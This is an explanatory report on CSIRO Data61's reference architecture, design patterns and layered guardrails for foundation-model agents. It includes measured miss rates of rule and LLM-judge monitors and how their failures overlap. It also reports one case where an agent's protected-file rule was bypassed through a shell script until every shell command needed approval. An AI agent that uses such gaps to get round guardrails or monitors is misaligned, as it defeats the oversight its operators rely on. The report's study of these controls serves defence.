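# CSIRO Data61's design patterns and reference architectures for foundation model agents

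## What is the Data61 reference architecture, and where did it come from?

The Data61 reference architecture is a template for designing software agents built around large AI models. It sets out the parts such an agent needs, including memory, planning and execution, and how they fit together. A team of software architects at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published it in November 2023 and revised it in April 2024.

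A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. An agent uses a foundation model to turn a user's goal into a plan, and carries out the plan with tools, stored knowledge or other agents. The user doesn't have to write a prompt for every step, as they would with a plain chatbot.

The other terms come from software architecture and are older than these agents. A reference architecture is a template of components and their relations that designers adapt to build a particular system. A design pattern is a reusable solution to one recurring design problem, written up with its context, benefits and drawbacks. A quality attribute is a property by which architects judge a design beyond its basic function, such as security, efficiency or accountability. For example, two agents may do the same job equally well, but only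 one may leave enough of a record to work out who was responsible for a mistake.

### The team and its papers

Qinghua Lu leads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group and is the only member from Australia on the United Nations' 40-person scientific panel on AI, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu* profile page. The group has about 40 full-time scientists and engineers, according to slides by Lu (2025), *Software Systems Research Group*. Liming Zhu, a frequent co-author, is a CSIRO research director and former head of Data61, according to CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu* profile page. The technical bookseller InformIT lists a third regular author, Xiwei Xu, as a principal research scientist specialising in software architecture. In May 2026, CSIRO (2026) announced that it would combine Data61 with its manufacturing research in a unit called CSIRO Technology and phase out the Data61 name.

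The team became interested in agents in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open-source programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had begun to split a single high-level goal into tasks without further prompting. In *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote that nobody had yet studied the design of such programs systematically. Researchers who published an agent's architecture tended to describe only one part of it, such as the memory. Two broad surveys listed the main parts but not how they relate, although the standard textbook definition of an architecture covers its elements, the relations among them and the properties of both. The team also worried about responsibility. When an agent calls outside tools and other agents, its owner, the model's provider and the tool suppliers may all share accountability for what it does, and nobody can apportion that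 accountability without a record of what happened.

The main papers came out in this order:

- April 2023: an architecture for foundation model systems in general, of which agents are one kind.
- November 2023: the agent reference architecture, first published by Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Building the Future of Responsible AI*. The April 2024 revision changed the title, shortened the text and expanded the treatment of guardrails, the runtime checks on what enters, leaves or happens inside an agent.
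- May 2024: a catalogue of 18 design patterns for agents.
- 2024 and 2025: a scheme for layered guardrails, and a taxonomy of what to record while an agent runs, under the name AgentOps.
- October 2025: a method for evaluating an agent's architecture, by Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArcEval*, which restates the 2023 architecture in simplified form.
- June 2026: a second reference architecture, by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*. It covers agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and resources that an agent loads during a task, and it builds on the 2023 work. The authors have since revised it, with evidence gathered as late as October 2026.

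The current text of the April 2023 paper, *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), divides a system into three layers: the deployed system, the operations that monitor it, and the supply chain that produces its components. Autonomous agents are one component of the first layer, and the November paper deals with the inside of that component. Lu, Zhu and colleagues expected foundation models to absorb more and more of the software around them, so that a component worth building today might be redundant after the next model release. They therefore put two quality attributes first: adaptability, a system's ability to adjust to changes while it runs, and modifiability, the ease with which developers can change it between runs. These priorities help explain why the team prefers small, replaceable parts.

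### How the team made the architecture

Lu and her co-authors followed a six-step method that Matthias Galster and Paris Avgeriou proposed in 2011 for deriving reference architectures from evidence. The first step was to choose a type of template, and they chose one that would apply across industries, draw on existing agents, and guide future designs.

Most of the evidence came from a systematic literature review, in which researchers find and select studies by a search procedure fixed in advance. The team searched four scholarly databases and Google Scholar for work on foundation models and agents, followed citations, and screened the results for quality, which left 57 studies. In the first version, Lu and colleagues list what they looked for in each study, namely the type of model the agent used, the agent's role, the external systems it dealt with, its components, and the patterns its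 designers had applied. The team also drew on its own experience of building two systems, an agent for scientific discovery and an assistant for responsible AI. It then assembled the recurring components into one structure, marked where a designer has a choice of pattern, and compared the structure with two existing agents.

A review of this kind is better at collecting what people have tried than at showing what works, since a component could enter the template because someone had proposed or used it, even if no one had measured its effect. The literature was also very young. In a section on threats to validity, which the revision omits, the authors acknowledge that they relied on papers that had not been peer reviewed, that they excluded anything from before 2021, and that their sorting of patterns may be biased. They add that the architecture may be incomplete because new studies were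 appearing almost every day.

### How a request moves through an agent

The architecture starts by dividing agents into coordinators and workers. Coordinators form a strategy and delegate tasks to other agents, tools or ordinary software. Workers plan and carry out specific tasks themselves, and may cooperate or compete with other agents in doing so.

In an example invented for this report, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and calls a payment tool. A customer writes that a kettle bought three weeks ago arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. A single worker agent could handle this request. A larger shop might use a coordinator that passes the order lookup to one worker and the policy check to another.

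The email first goes to what the team calls interaction engineering, which has two halves. The first, context engineering, gathers and structures the information needed to understand the goal, in this case the email, the attached photograph and the customer's account. A component called a goal creator then works out what the customer wants. A simple goal creator relies on what the person has written, while a more ambitious one anticipates goals from screen recordings, mouse clicks or gestures. The goal creator also takes account of a persona, which describes the agent's role, style, abilities and limits. The shop might have set up this agent as a refund clerk with no power to change prices. Once the user has confirmed the goal, the second half, prompt and response engineering, turns it into instructions for the model, usually by filling in a template. A fixed template makes the model's answers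 more regular, so other software can read them more easily.

The model can use only the text that fits in its context window, which the architecture treats as the agent's short-term memory. The window holds the agent's configuration (the refund clerk persona, for instance), recent events such as the email, and the state of the current task. Lu and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 in late 2023, whose window was limited to 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. Everything else goes into long-term memory, which keeps the full history of events along with accumulated knowledge and experience. The model cannot use long-term memory until a retrieval step selects the relevant items and copies them into the window. If the same customer also reported a cracked kettle last month, the agent will consider that only if retrieval finds the earlier case.

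Next, the agent makes a plan, which for the kettle might have four steps: find the order, confirm the date and price, compare them with the policy, and pay. The agent can ask the model for the whole plan in one query, or query it again at each step. Querying at each step takes more calls, but it lets the agent change the plan if, say, the order record shows that the shop has already refunded the kettle. The architecture also provides for reflection, in which the agent itself, another model or a person criticises the plan and the agent refines it.

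The execution engine then carries out the plan. Its task executor performs the steps, while a task monitor tracks their status and manages the queue, so that the payment can wait for the result of the policy check. The executor can draw on the model's existing knowledge or on documents it retrieves from outside, such as the shop's current policy. For anything else, it needs tools. A selector searches a registry, a marketplace or the web for a suitable one, and a ranking component can compare the candidates' performance. The architecture also includes a generator that creates new tools or agents from a description in ordinary language. A shop would probably not want the generator involved in its payments, and a designer can leave it out because the template is meant to be adapted. The results of each step go back into short-term memory, and the agent ends by writing a reply to the customer.

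All of these parts depend on the choice of model, which Lu and colleagues call one of the most critical decisions. The shop can use an external model from a provider, which costs less and may be more accurate across a wide range of tasks. It can fine-tune such a model by training it further on its own refund cases. It can also build a model in-house from scratch, which gives it complete control but is very expensive. In the paper on foundation model systems, Lu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning does not carry over to a different base model, and that faults from the original training may remain because the buyer had no control over that training. An agent can also run on several models at once to make its reasoning more reliable.

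A further group of components, the responsible-AI plugins, has the specific job of stopping a payment that the policy forbids. These plugins monitor, constrain, record or explain what the agent does.

### The test on MetaGPT and HuggingGPT

The team evaluated the template by looking for its components in the published papers and documentation of two agents from 2023, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with several agents playing different roles to produce a program together. HuggingGPT uses a language model to split up a request and choose specialised AI models for each part from the Hugging Face collection. MetaGPT fills 15 of the 17 rows in the mapping table, and HuggingGPT fills 11.

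| Found in | Components |
|---|---|
| Both agents | Dialogue interface, goal creator working from the user's stated goal, prompt generator, short-term memory, single-path planning, step-by-step model queries, task executor, explainer, external model |
| MetaGPT only | Persona creator, long-term memory, self-reflection, cooperation by roles, tool/agent generator, guardrails |
| HuggingGPT only | Tool/agent detector, black box recorder |
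| No row in the table | Goal creator working from screen activity and gestures, multi-path planning, whole plan in one query, reflection by other agents or people, cooperation by voting or debate, continuous risk assessor, registries for component origins and versions, fine-tuned or in-house models |

From this Lu and colleagues conclude that the architecture is "complete and usable", on the ground that both agents can be mapped onto it.

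The evidence is too thin to support the word "complete". A template is incomplete if some agent has an important part for which the template has no place. Every row of the table, however, starts from a component already in the template, so the exercise could find components missing from the agents but was unlikely to find any missing from the template. In the first version, Lu and colleagues conceded that a few components went untested because neither agent used them, but the last line of the table lists at least ten. The team was also partly checking the template against systems it had drawn on, since the first version cites HuggingGPT as an example of step-by-step planning and MetaGPT as a source for the persona creator. The revision cites other systems at both points.

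Some of the matches are loose. The table lists MetaGPT's constraints as guardrails, but these are an attribute in a role's description, like its name and goal. The revised paper defines guardrails as a layer between the model and other components that controls inputs and outputs. An instruction to follow a rule is much weaker than a separate check that can block a breach. If only the refund agent's prompt tells it never to pay more than the order value, the payment tool will still accept a larger sum.

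The text also doesn't match the table on safety features. According to the discussion, both agents have incorporated responsible-AI patterns "including guardrails, black box recorder, explainer". In the table, both have the explainer, but only MetaGPT has guardrails and only HuggingGPT has a black box recorder. The sentence is correct if it describes the two systems together, but a reader could easily think each had all three.

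The claim that the architecture is "usable" has a little more support. The mapping shows that one vocabulary can describe two quite different agents and identify their differences, such as only one having long-term memory, which helps an architect compare designs. But nobody in the study built an agent from the template or measured whether an agent with these components is safer, cheaper or easier to audit than one without them. The team had reached the same conclusion, in the same words, about its architecture for foundation model systems after mapping a single chatbot of its own.

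In their 2026 paper on agent skills, Xia and colleagues used a harder test. They rated eight systems on nine responsibilities each, under rules that allowed a rating of "partial" or "not established", and gave one of those two ratings in 15 of the 72 cases. They warn that all eight systems came from their own review, which can favour the proposed structure. They also ran checks inside two working agents, one of which, LangChain's Deep Agents, was not in the review. In Deep Agents, a rule against changing a protected file stopped the built-in file tools, but a script run through the command shell still overwrote the file. The researchers closed that route by requiring approval for every shell command.

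## Which design patterns does the catalogue offer, and how does a designer choose?

The reference architecture marks the points where a designer has a choice, and the pattern catalogue describes the options. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) starts from the 57-study review behind the architecture. The team then searched grey literature (material from outside academic journals and conferences) and read products' official websites and documentation to see who already used each solution. The first version of the catalogue, in May 2024, had 16 patterns. A revision added the agent adapter and the agent evaluator.

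### The template

Liu and colleagues describe every pattern under the same headings. Their entry for retrieval augmented generation, a way to give an agent facts that its model never learned, shows how the headings work:

- Context, the situation in which the problem arises: a model knows little about a specialised field or a company's private records unless someone has trained it on them.
- Problem: how can the agent reason with information that was not in the training data?
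- Forces, the competing demands that make the problem hard: the agent needs the knowledge to reason reliably, but training a model on it takes a lot of computing power, and the data may be too confidential to use for training.
- Solution: developers index the documents in a form that software can search by meaning. For each query, the agent finds the most relevant passages, ranks and filters them, and adds the best to the prompt.
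- Consequences, both good and bad: the knowledge is easy to update and nobody has to retrain the model, but someone has to maintain the index, and the model still relies mainly on its original training.
- Known uses: LinkedIn searches case studies this way to answer its users, and a tutoring agent built on GPT-3.5 answers students' questions from an open-source mathematics textbook.
- Related patterns: retrieval can complement every other pattern in the catalogue.

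Liu and colleagues also list data privacy as a benefit, but that benefit depends on where the model runs. The retrieved passages go into the prompt, so a shop that uses an outside provider's model sends them to that provider. In the pattern's summary, Liu and colleagues limit the privacy claim to systems that run on the owner's premises, but they omit this condition from the list of benefits.

### Goals and plans

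The catalogue calls a goal creator passive if it relies on what the user types, and proactive if it also monitors the screen or the user's gestures. A passive one is simple to use, but a vague request can lead to a wrong answer. A proactive one can help people whose disabilities make a text dialogue difficult. But it costs more and has to tell users what it is capturing without interrupting them too often.

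Either kind can pass its result to a prompt/response optimiser, which fits prompts and answers to a template. The optimiser's main drawback is maintenance, since one change in requirements may force developers to edit many templates.

The next two choices, how often the agent queries the model and how many routes the plan contains, are easy to confuse. One-shot querying generates the whole plan in a single call, which is fast and cheap but may oversimplify a complex task and give little explanation of the reasoning. Incremental querying calls the model at each step, which allows more context and a fuller explanation but takes more time and money.

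A single-path plan generator produces a plan in which each step leads to only one next step. Such a plan is efficient and easy to follow, but leaves little room for different preferences. A multi-path plan generator offers several options at each step, which suits complex tasks and lets users choose, but requires more communication between user and agent. Single-path planning differs from one-shot querying, because an agent can query the model at every step and still follow a single path. Liu and colleagues blur this distinction a little by citing chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, as an example of both.

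### Review and cooperation

Three patterns deal with mistakes in a plan. In self-reflection, the agent reviews and corrects its own reasoning. This requires no other party, but the review is only as good as the agent's ability to judge its own work.

In cross-reflection, a different agent or model reads the logged plan and reasoning, suggests changes, and repeats the process until it approves the plan. A specialist reviewer may catch errors that the first agent cannot, so Liu and colleagues list greater certainty in reasoning as a benefit. They also list uncertainty as a drawback, because the result depends on the reviewer.

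Cross-reflection also complicates accountability. Suppose a reviewing agent's feedback leads the refund agent to refund a kettle that the policy excludes. The shop has to work out whether the fault lay with the original plan, the review or the model behind either. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations can share responsibility but usually cannot delegate accountability. The shop therefore still has to answer for the refund, and it needs a record of which suggestion changed the plan.

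In human reflection, the user or an expert reviews the agent's plan and can contest it before the agent acts. However, their feedback can be vague or biased, and each round takes time.

When several agents work on the same task, they also need a way to settle on a result:

- In voting-based cooperation, one agent puts the options to the others and collects their votes. A record of the votes shows who supported what, but a few agents may gain most of the power to decide.
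- In role-based cooperation, each agent has a job, such as planning the work, assigning it or doing it. This makes responsibilities clear and lets the system replace an agent that fails. Agents in different roles may also come at different prices.
- In debate-based cooperation, agents exchange answers and arguments until they agree or reach a fixed number of rounds. The arguments leave a readable trail, but the method needs capable agents and becomes harder to manage as their number grows.

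All three require extra communication in return for a wider range of views, but that range may be limited. In a study that Liu and colleagues list as a known use of voting, Yang and colleagues compared human voters with agents based on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 in choices among 24 urban projects. The agents tended to choose alike, while the people's preferences were diverse. Agents that run on the same model may also share its mistakes, in which case a large majority is weak evidence that the answer is right.

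### Supporting components

The last four patterns support the rest of the agent. Multimodal guardrails can check images, audio and video as well as text. They make the agent safer, but they require more computation, and their decisions can be hard to explain.

A tool/agent registry lists the available tools and agents with details such as ability and price. The registry makes them easier to find and compare, but it can also become a single point of failure, and whoever runs it could manipulate the listings. An agent adapter translates between the agent and a tool, reading the tool's manual if necessary. Developers don't have to write a separate interface for each tool, but they have to check the adapter's output. For example, an adapter that sent an amount in cents to a payment tool that takes dollars would refund a hundred times too much.

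The agent evaluator runs test cases on the agent and its components during development and in operation. It can expose boundary cases and near misses if developers supply good test cases and find a sensible way to score the results.

### The decision model and the refund agent

To help designers choose, Liu and colleagues drew a decision model, a diagram that links design questions to patterns. Patterns under opposite answers to a question are alternatives, such as one-shot and incremental querying. Patterns under the same answer can complement each other, such as a registry for finding a tool and an adapter for connecting to it. The diagram shows strengths in green and trade-offs in orange. Because it leaves out attributes that two alternatives share, a designer deciding whether the agent needs either one has to consult the full entries.

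The model has no set order for choosing patterns, because they belong to different components that developers can build separately. The choices still affect one another. For example, self-reflection requires repeated queries, so adding it to a one-shot plan loses some of the saving from querying only once.

For the refund agent, the designer might choose a passive goal creator, which is enough because the customer has already described the cracked kettle and attached a photograph. A template could give the payment tool the fields it needs, and retrieval could supply the current refund policy. Because refunds are routine, the designer might choose a single path, with a query at each step in case the shop has already paid. Staff could review any refund above a set amount. A small shop with three tools can do without a registry, and probably without a second agent.

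The number of model calls is one measure of how much computation planning takes. Suppose the plan has five steps, from finding the order to replying to the customer. A multi-path version might have three levels, with three options at each branch. The agent would first choose how to confirm the damage, then whether to offer a refund, a replacement or store credit, and then whether to act at once, after a return or after staff approval. Expanding every branch produces 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 candidate steps. The counts below are this report's own arithmetic and assume that one call can propose all three options at a branch.

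| Way of planning | Candidate steps | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, five-step plan | 5 | 1 |
| Incremental, five-step plan | 5 | 5 |
| Multi-path, with a person choosing one option at each level | 9 | 3 |
| Multi-path, with every branch expanded | 39 | 13 |

The last row excludes any calls to compare the 27 complete plans. Multi-path planning can take far fewer calls if a person chooses between options as the plan develops, which is one of the uses Liu and colleagues describe, but someone must then be available at every level. For a cracked kettle, making five calls along a single path seems worthwhile for the chance to stop before paying twice.

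### Use in the team's own projects

Liu and colleagues report two software projects that applied some of the patterns. One of them, Universal Task Assistant, helps people use mobile apps. Its proactive goal creator captures the screen and detects the elements on it. According to CSIRO's *UTA* page, which calls the program UI Task Automator, it can carry out tasks on any app without extra work by the app's developer.

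The other project is Prompt Sapper, a tool for building AI services from linked prompts without writing code. Its built-in assistant uses a passive goal creator to draw out requirements, an optimiser to refine task descriptions, and a registry to manage the components. In *Prompt Sapper*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the tool with 18 people and its AI assistants with another 12. They found that the tool saved time compared with ordinary programming and that the assistants made the design phase more efficient.

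These studies are evidence for Prompt Sapper as a whole. Cheng and colleagues did not set out to measure what each pattern contributed, and their paper came out almost a year before the catalogue. The two projects show that the patterns can describe working software, as do the lists of known uses. A designer can't learn from these projects how much accuracy a second reviewer adds, or when five calls are worth making instead of one.

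Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits and drawbacks in the catalogue are quality attributes that "still require quantification". For accountability, they suggest measuring responsibility, auditability and redress separately. Until someone makes such measurements, the catalogue works best as a list of questions to ask about a design.

### A later taxonomy of options

Another paper from the team, *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024), goes further in comparing the choices. It classifies 74 options from a systematic review of 66 studies. The updated version covers studies up to July 2025.

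Zhou and colleagues offer many of the catalogue's patterns as options, including both plan generators and the three forms of reflection. They add a fourth form, reflection on feedback from the environment, such as an error message after an action. They also cover choices that have no pattern of their own in the catalogue, such as the format of the agent's memory and the source of its model, but they do not include guardrails among the options.

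The main addition is a matrix that rates each option, from strongly positive to strongly negative, on nine qualities: performance, reliability, robustness, resilience, security, maintainability, responsible and trustworthy AI, usability and compatibility. Multi-path planning, for example, scores strongly positive for robustness and usability but strongly negative for maintainability, because developers find it hard to test and reproduce what the agent does. The maintainability problem is missing from the catalogue, which lists only communication overhead as a drawback of that pattern.

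Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that audits company accounts. They choose a single path with self-checking, a coordinator that leaves other agents to manage their own subtasks, and long-term memory, because the agent's findings must be reliable and traceable, while speed matters less. By the same reasoning, a single path would suit the refund agent, whose payments may also need an audit.

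The team surveyed 12 experts to validate the work, half from universities and half from industry. On a five-point scale, the taxonomy averaged 4.63 for completeness, and the matrix averaged 4.17 for clarity and 4.58 for usefulness. These scores are opinions from a questionnaire that took 20 to 40 minutes, and the team recruited some of the academics because they had written studies in the review. The experts did not check every rating in the matrix. They asked for a way to quantify the effects and for a separate column on cost.

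Zhou and colleagues based the ratings on the most common trend in the literature, and say the ratings indicate the likely direction of an effect but not its size. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they excluded grey literature, so the taxonomy may describe research prototypes better than commercial agents. The matrix makes trade-offs easier to compare, but it doesn't supply the measurements the catalogue lacks.

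### The objection that the catalogue has no theory

In January 2026, Dao, Lam and colleagues argued in *Agentic Design Patterns* that the Data61 team's architecture and catalogue collect features observed in existing agents, without a theory of why the parts interact as they do. They also argued that many of the patterns are only high-level choices, such as which plan generator to use. In the classic 1995 book *Design Patterns*, by contrast, a pattern specifies how parts of a program work together to solve a recurring problem.

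The criticism fits some entries better than others. "Single-path plan generator" names a choice more than a structure, and the catalogue gives little detail on how to build one. But the agent adapter resembles a pattern of the same name in the 1995 book. Dao and colleagues themselves classify the catalogue as "specific" in their comparison table and mark it as related to the older tradition.

Dao and colleagues start from systems theory instead. Their framework divides an agent into five subsystems, for reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents. From these and from solutions in the literature, they derive 12 patterns. For instance, an "Integrator" checks incoming information before it reaches the reasoning subsystem, and a "Recorder" saves the agent's state so the agent can return to it later. Several others describe familiar techniques, including planning,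 retrieval, tool use and reflection. They say their contribution is mainly to organise these ideas.

Dao and colleagues' alternative is no better tested than the Data61 team's work. They mapped ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, onto their five subsystems. They found that it lacked learning and communication, and recommended some of their own patterns as remedies. They did not report building a revised version or comparing it with the original. The exercise has the same weakness as the Data61 team's mapping of MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, because they looked for parts that their framework already contains. They call their work "primarily conceptual" and name quantitative benchmarking as a critical next step.

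Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, also find existing catalogues too narrow or not formal enough. Their own has 46 patterns and uses an international standard for describing how organisations work. Designers write obligations, permissions and prohibitions as tokens that people and agents hold and can pass on, so that software can trace who delegated what to whom. In the refund example, this record could show whether the reviewing agent had the authority to change a payment. Milosevic and Rabhi tested the approach on only one system, for clinical trial matching. Formal checks can confirm that a design follows its stated rules, but it would still take an experiment to find out whether a second agent's review prevents bad refunds.

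## How are responsible-AI guardrails built into an agent?

The 2023 architecture puts its safety features into a set of responsible-AI plugins. Some of these, the guardrails, can intervene while the agent is working. The others mainly help people notice a problem or trace its cause. Lu and colleagues describe six kinds of plugin:

- The continuous risk assessor tracks measures of risk while the agent runs, so that its owner can notice misuse or falling reliability. For the refund agent, one measure might be the share of refunds that staff later reverse.
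- The black box recorder logs what enters and leaves every component, including the model, the tools and the other plugins. Each entry carries a time and a location, and Lu and colleagues suggest a blockchain to stop anyone altering the log. With this record, the shop can work out whether a bad refund began with the model, a tool or a guardrail.
- Guardrails check what goes into and comes out of the model, and can block or change it.
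- The explainer describes the agent's role, abilities and limits, and gives reasons for its outputs. Lu and colleagues warn that these explanations are hard to verify, so an auditor should trust the log more.
- The AI bill of materials is a supply-chain record for a model, a tool or another agent. It can include risk measures and verifiable credentials. The agent can refuse to run a component of doubtful origin.
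- The co-versioning registry tracks the versions of foundation models and their fine-tuned variants, several of which may be in service at once. If errors rise after an update, the shop can find out which versions were running.

Lu and colleagues explain what each plugin is for but leave most of its construction to the designer. For example, they don't specify which risks the assessor should measure.

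### Five positions for a guardrail

A guardrail can rely on a knowledge base of rules, a small specialised model or a foundation model. Lu and colleagues distinguish five positions:

- Input guardrails check what the user sends. They can refuse a prompt, or remove personal information before the model receives it.
- Output guardrails check what the model produces, and can edit it or hold it back.
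- Retrieval guardrails check the documents that the agent fetches.
- Execution guardrails check what passes to and from tools, for instance against lists of permitted and forbidden actions.
- Intermediate guardrails check each step of the work. They decide whether the agent should carry out an action, call the model or give a prepared response.

Execution guardrails matter especially for agents, because tools can move money or delete files. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) cites research in which a model's safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to its tool calls. It also cites tests in which ToolSafe, a guardrail that checks each step, cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average under attack and improved performance on legitimate tasks by about 10%.

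A guardrail can also help the agent correct itself. The system in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercepts every tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or returns feedback, such as a note that the user's ID is missing. The agent can revise its plan and try again, up to a set number of times.

The catalogue's multimodal guardrails pattern extends these checks to images, audio and video. In the refund example, it could blur an address label in the photograph of the kettle. Liu and colleagues place guardrails between the model and every other component, including memory, because one bad input can affect all the reasoning that follows. Developers have to collect a large and varied set of examples, as well as deal with the extra computation and the hard-to-explain decisions.

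Liu and colleagues list NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard and a collection of ready-made checks from the company Guardrails AI as known uses of multimodal guardrails. Their descriptions of these products don't mention images, audio or video, so the list is better evidence that guardrails in general are used than that multimodal ones are.

### The taxonomy

The team covers guardrails most fully in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 32 studies from a March 2024 search. Most of the guardrails in those studies protected only one thing, such as the prompt or the model's output, so there was no second check if that one failed.

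Shamsujjoha and colleagues identify 14 quality attributes for guardrails. Seven of them are qualities that a guardrail protects in the agent: accuracy, efficiency, privacy, security, safety, fairness and compliance. The rest describe the guardrail itself:

- generalisability, or how well it works in unfamiliar situations
- customisability, or how easily its owner can tailor it
- adaptability, or how well it adjusts to new threats without manual changes
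- traceability, or whether it keeps a trail of decisions
- portability, or how easily developers can move it to another agent
- interoperability, or how well it works with other systems
- interpretability, or whether people can understand its decisions

Shamsujjoha and colleagues present all 14 in one list, but a designer should treat the two groups differently, because an organization with one agent needs privacy but can do without portability.

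The taxonomy then sets out the design options.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues list 13 actions a guardrail can take. It can block, filter, flag, modify or validate content. It can also retry a step, fall back to an earlier one, defer a task, isolate a component, or send something to a person for approval or to another agent for evaluation. The last two actions are parallel calls, which send the same request several times and keep the best answer, and redundancy, which provides backup components. Both are ordinary reliability measures, so the team uses "guardrail" to mean more than a check that stops bad actions.

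A guardrail can apply to a stage of the pipeline (prompts, intermediate results or final results) or to an artifact the agent uses or produces, such as goals, memory, plans, tools and other agents. Shamsujjoha and colleagues match each of these targets with suitable actions. For example, a guardrail can flag, modify or validate the agent's reasoning, or ask a person to step in. They inferred some of these matches and offer them as illustrations.

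A guardrail can apply the same rules everywhere or vary them by priority or context. For example, a shop might set a hard, non-negotiable rule never to refund more than the customer paid, and a soft, flexible rule to reject claims after 30 days.

**Scope.** Rules can come from an industry's regulations, an organisation's policies, a development team's technical limits or a user's preferences.

**Modality.** A guardrail can handle one type of data or several.

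Guardrails can use fixed rules, machine learning or both. Fixed rules are predictable but handle unforeseen situations poorly. Machine learning can adapt, but it needs data and computing power. A hybrid combines the two but makes the system more complex.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues also name autonomy as a design dimension in one of their research questions, but they give no separate account of it.

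### The layers in the refund agent

The layered architecture takes its name from the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every protective layer has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shamsujjoha and colleagues define each layer by a quality attribute, a pipeline stage, an artifact or a combination of these. One layer might protect privacy in prompts, and another might keep tools secure. Monitoring software records what each guardrail does and can switch on others as needed.

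For the customer with the cracked kettle, the layers might look like this:

| Target | What the guardrail checks | What it does on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Does the email contain a card number or other data the model doesn't need? | Removes the data and continues |
| Goal | Is the request within the refund clerk's role? | Blocks it and alerts staff |
| Knowledge base | Is the retrieved refund policy the current one? | Blocks the old policy and searches again |
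| Plan | Does the agent look for an earlier refund before it pays? | Returns the plan for revision |
| Tool | Is the refund no more than the price paid, and is it going to the original card? | Blocks the payment and asks staff to review it |
| Final result | Does the reply match the payment and leave out other customers' details? | Corrects the reply or sends a standard one |

Suppose the agent misreads the price of a $40 kettle as $400. The email, goal, policy and plan are all correct, so the first four guardrails detect no problem. The tool guardrail compares the amount with the order and blocks the payment. If that check fails, the last guardrail may detect the wrong amount in the reply, but by then the shop has paid. Only one of the six layers can prevent this mistake, so the number of layers in a diagram can overstate the protection against any one failure.

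### Do the layers fail together?

When several guardrail layers can catch the same kind of mistake, the benefit depends on whether they miss the same cases. Shamsujjoha and colleagues say that different layers miss different cases, but they don't measure this.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 improper refunds, and three checks each miss 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or about one refund. If all three checks miss the same cases, 100 refunds get through, because the second and third checks catch nothing that the first missed.

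In a more realistic mixed case, every check misses the same 50 difficult refunds, and each independently misses 50 of the other 950. About 53 refunds would get past two checks, and about 50 would get past three. The third check adds almost nothing, although it catches 90% of improper refunds when tested alone.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI systems safe, most of which work through training. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single method that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven methods and concluded that the ones that take few resources share almost all their weaknesses. Their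 analysis is theoretical and does not cover runtime guardrails.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for checks on agents' actions. The test used 560 actions that a guardrail should block. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang converted each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

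n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of cases that all the layers miss, and g is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. Three independent checks that each miss 10% give n = 3, and three identical ones give n = 1. The mixed case above gives about 1.3.

| Pair tested by Yang | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
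| Rules and a Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

Combining rules with a judge came close to the ideal of two full layers, while combining two judges fell well short. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges, the pairs were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.43 layers. These results also weaken the case for using cross-reflection, the catalogue's pattern in which a second model reviews the first one's plan, to catch what the first model missed.

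A better score for one layer may not improve the whole stack either. Yang added rules for cloud computing that reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Yang found no significant correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but the formal test for independence was inconclusive. The evidence is also limited because the cases came from the same project as the rules, and no attacker was adapting to the checks. On a set of cases from another team, the failures of paired rules and judges were about halfway between independent and completely overlapping. Even checks that fail independently can miss many cases, and the rules missed 52.9% of those in an area they were not written for.

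The scores also depend on how requests for human review are counted. One judge often requested review instead of blocking an action. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. So if a shop's guardrails send doubtful refunds to staff, those refunds count as stopped only if the payment waits for an answer.

### Permissions and system design

A guardrail also has to be in the right place. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect with eight arrangements of runtime controls. A gateway between an agent and its tools can read requests in full, but only those that pass through it. A monitor in the operating system can detect almost every action but can't read the contents, so it could show that the refund agent contacted the payment service, but not whether the agent requested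 $40 or $400. Toyoda and colleagues worked out most of this coverage by analysis, and their test workload used four of the 15 routes.

Some controls therefore work better as limits on the agent's permissions. The shop could give the agent a payment credential that only allows refunds on existing orders, to the original card, and for no more than the price paid. The payment service would then reject the $400 refund even if every guardrail missed it.

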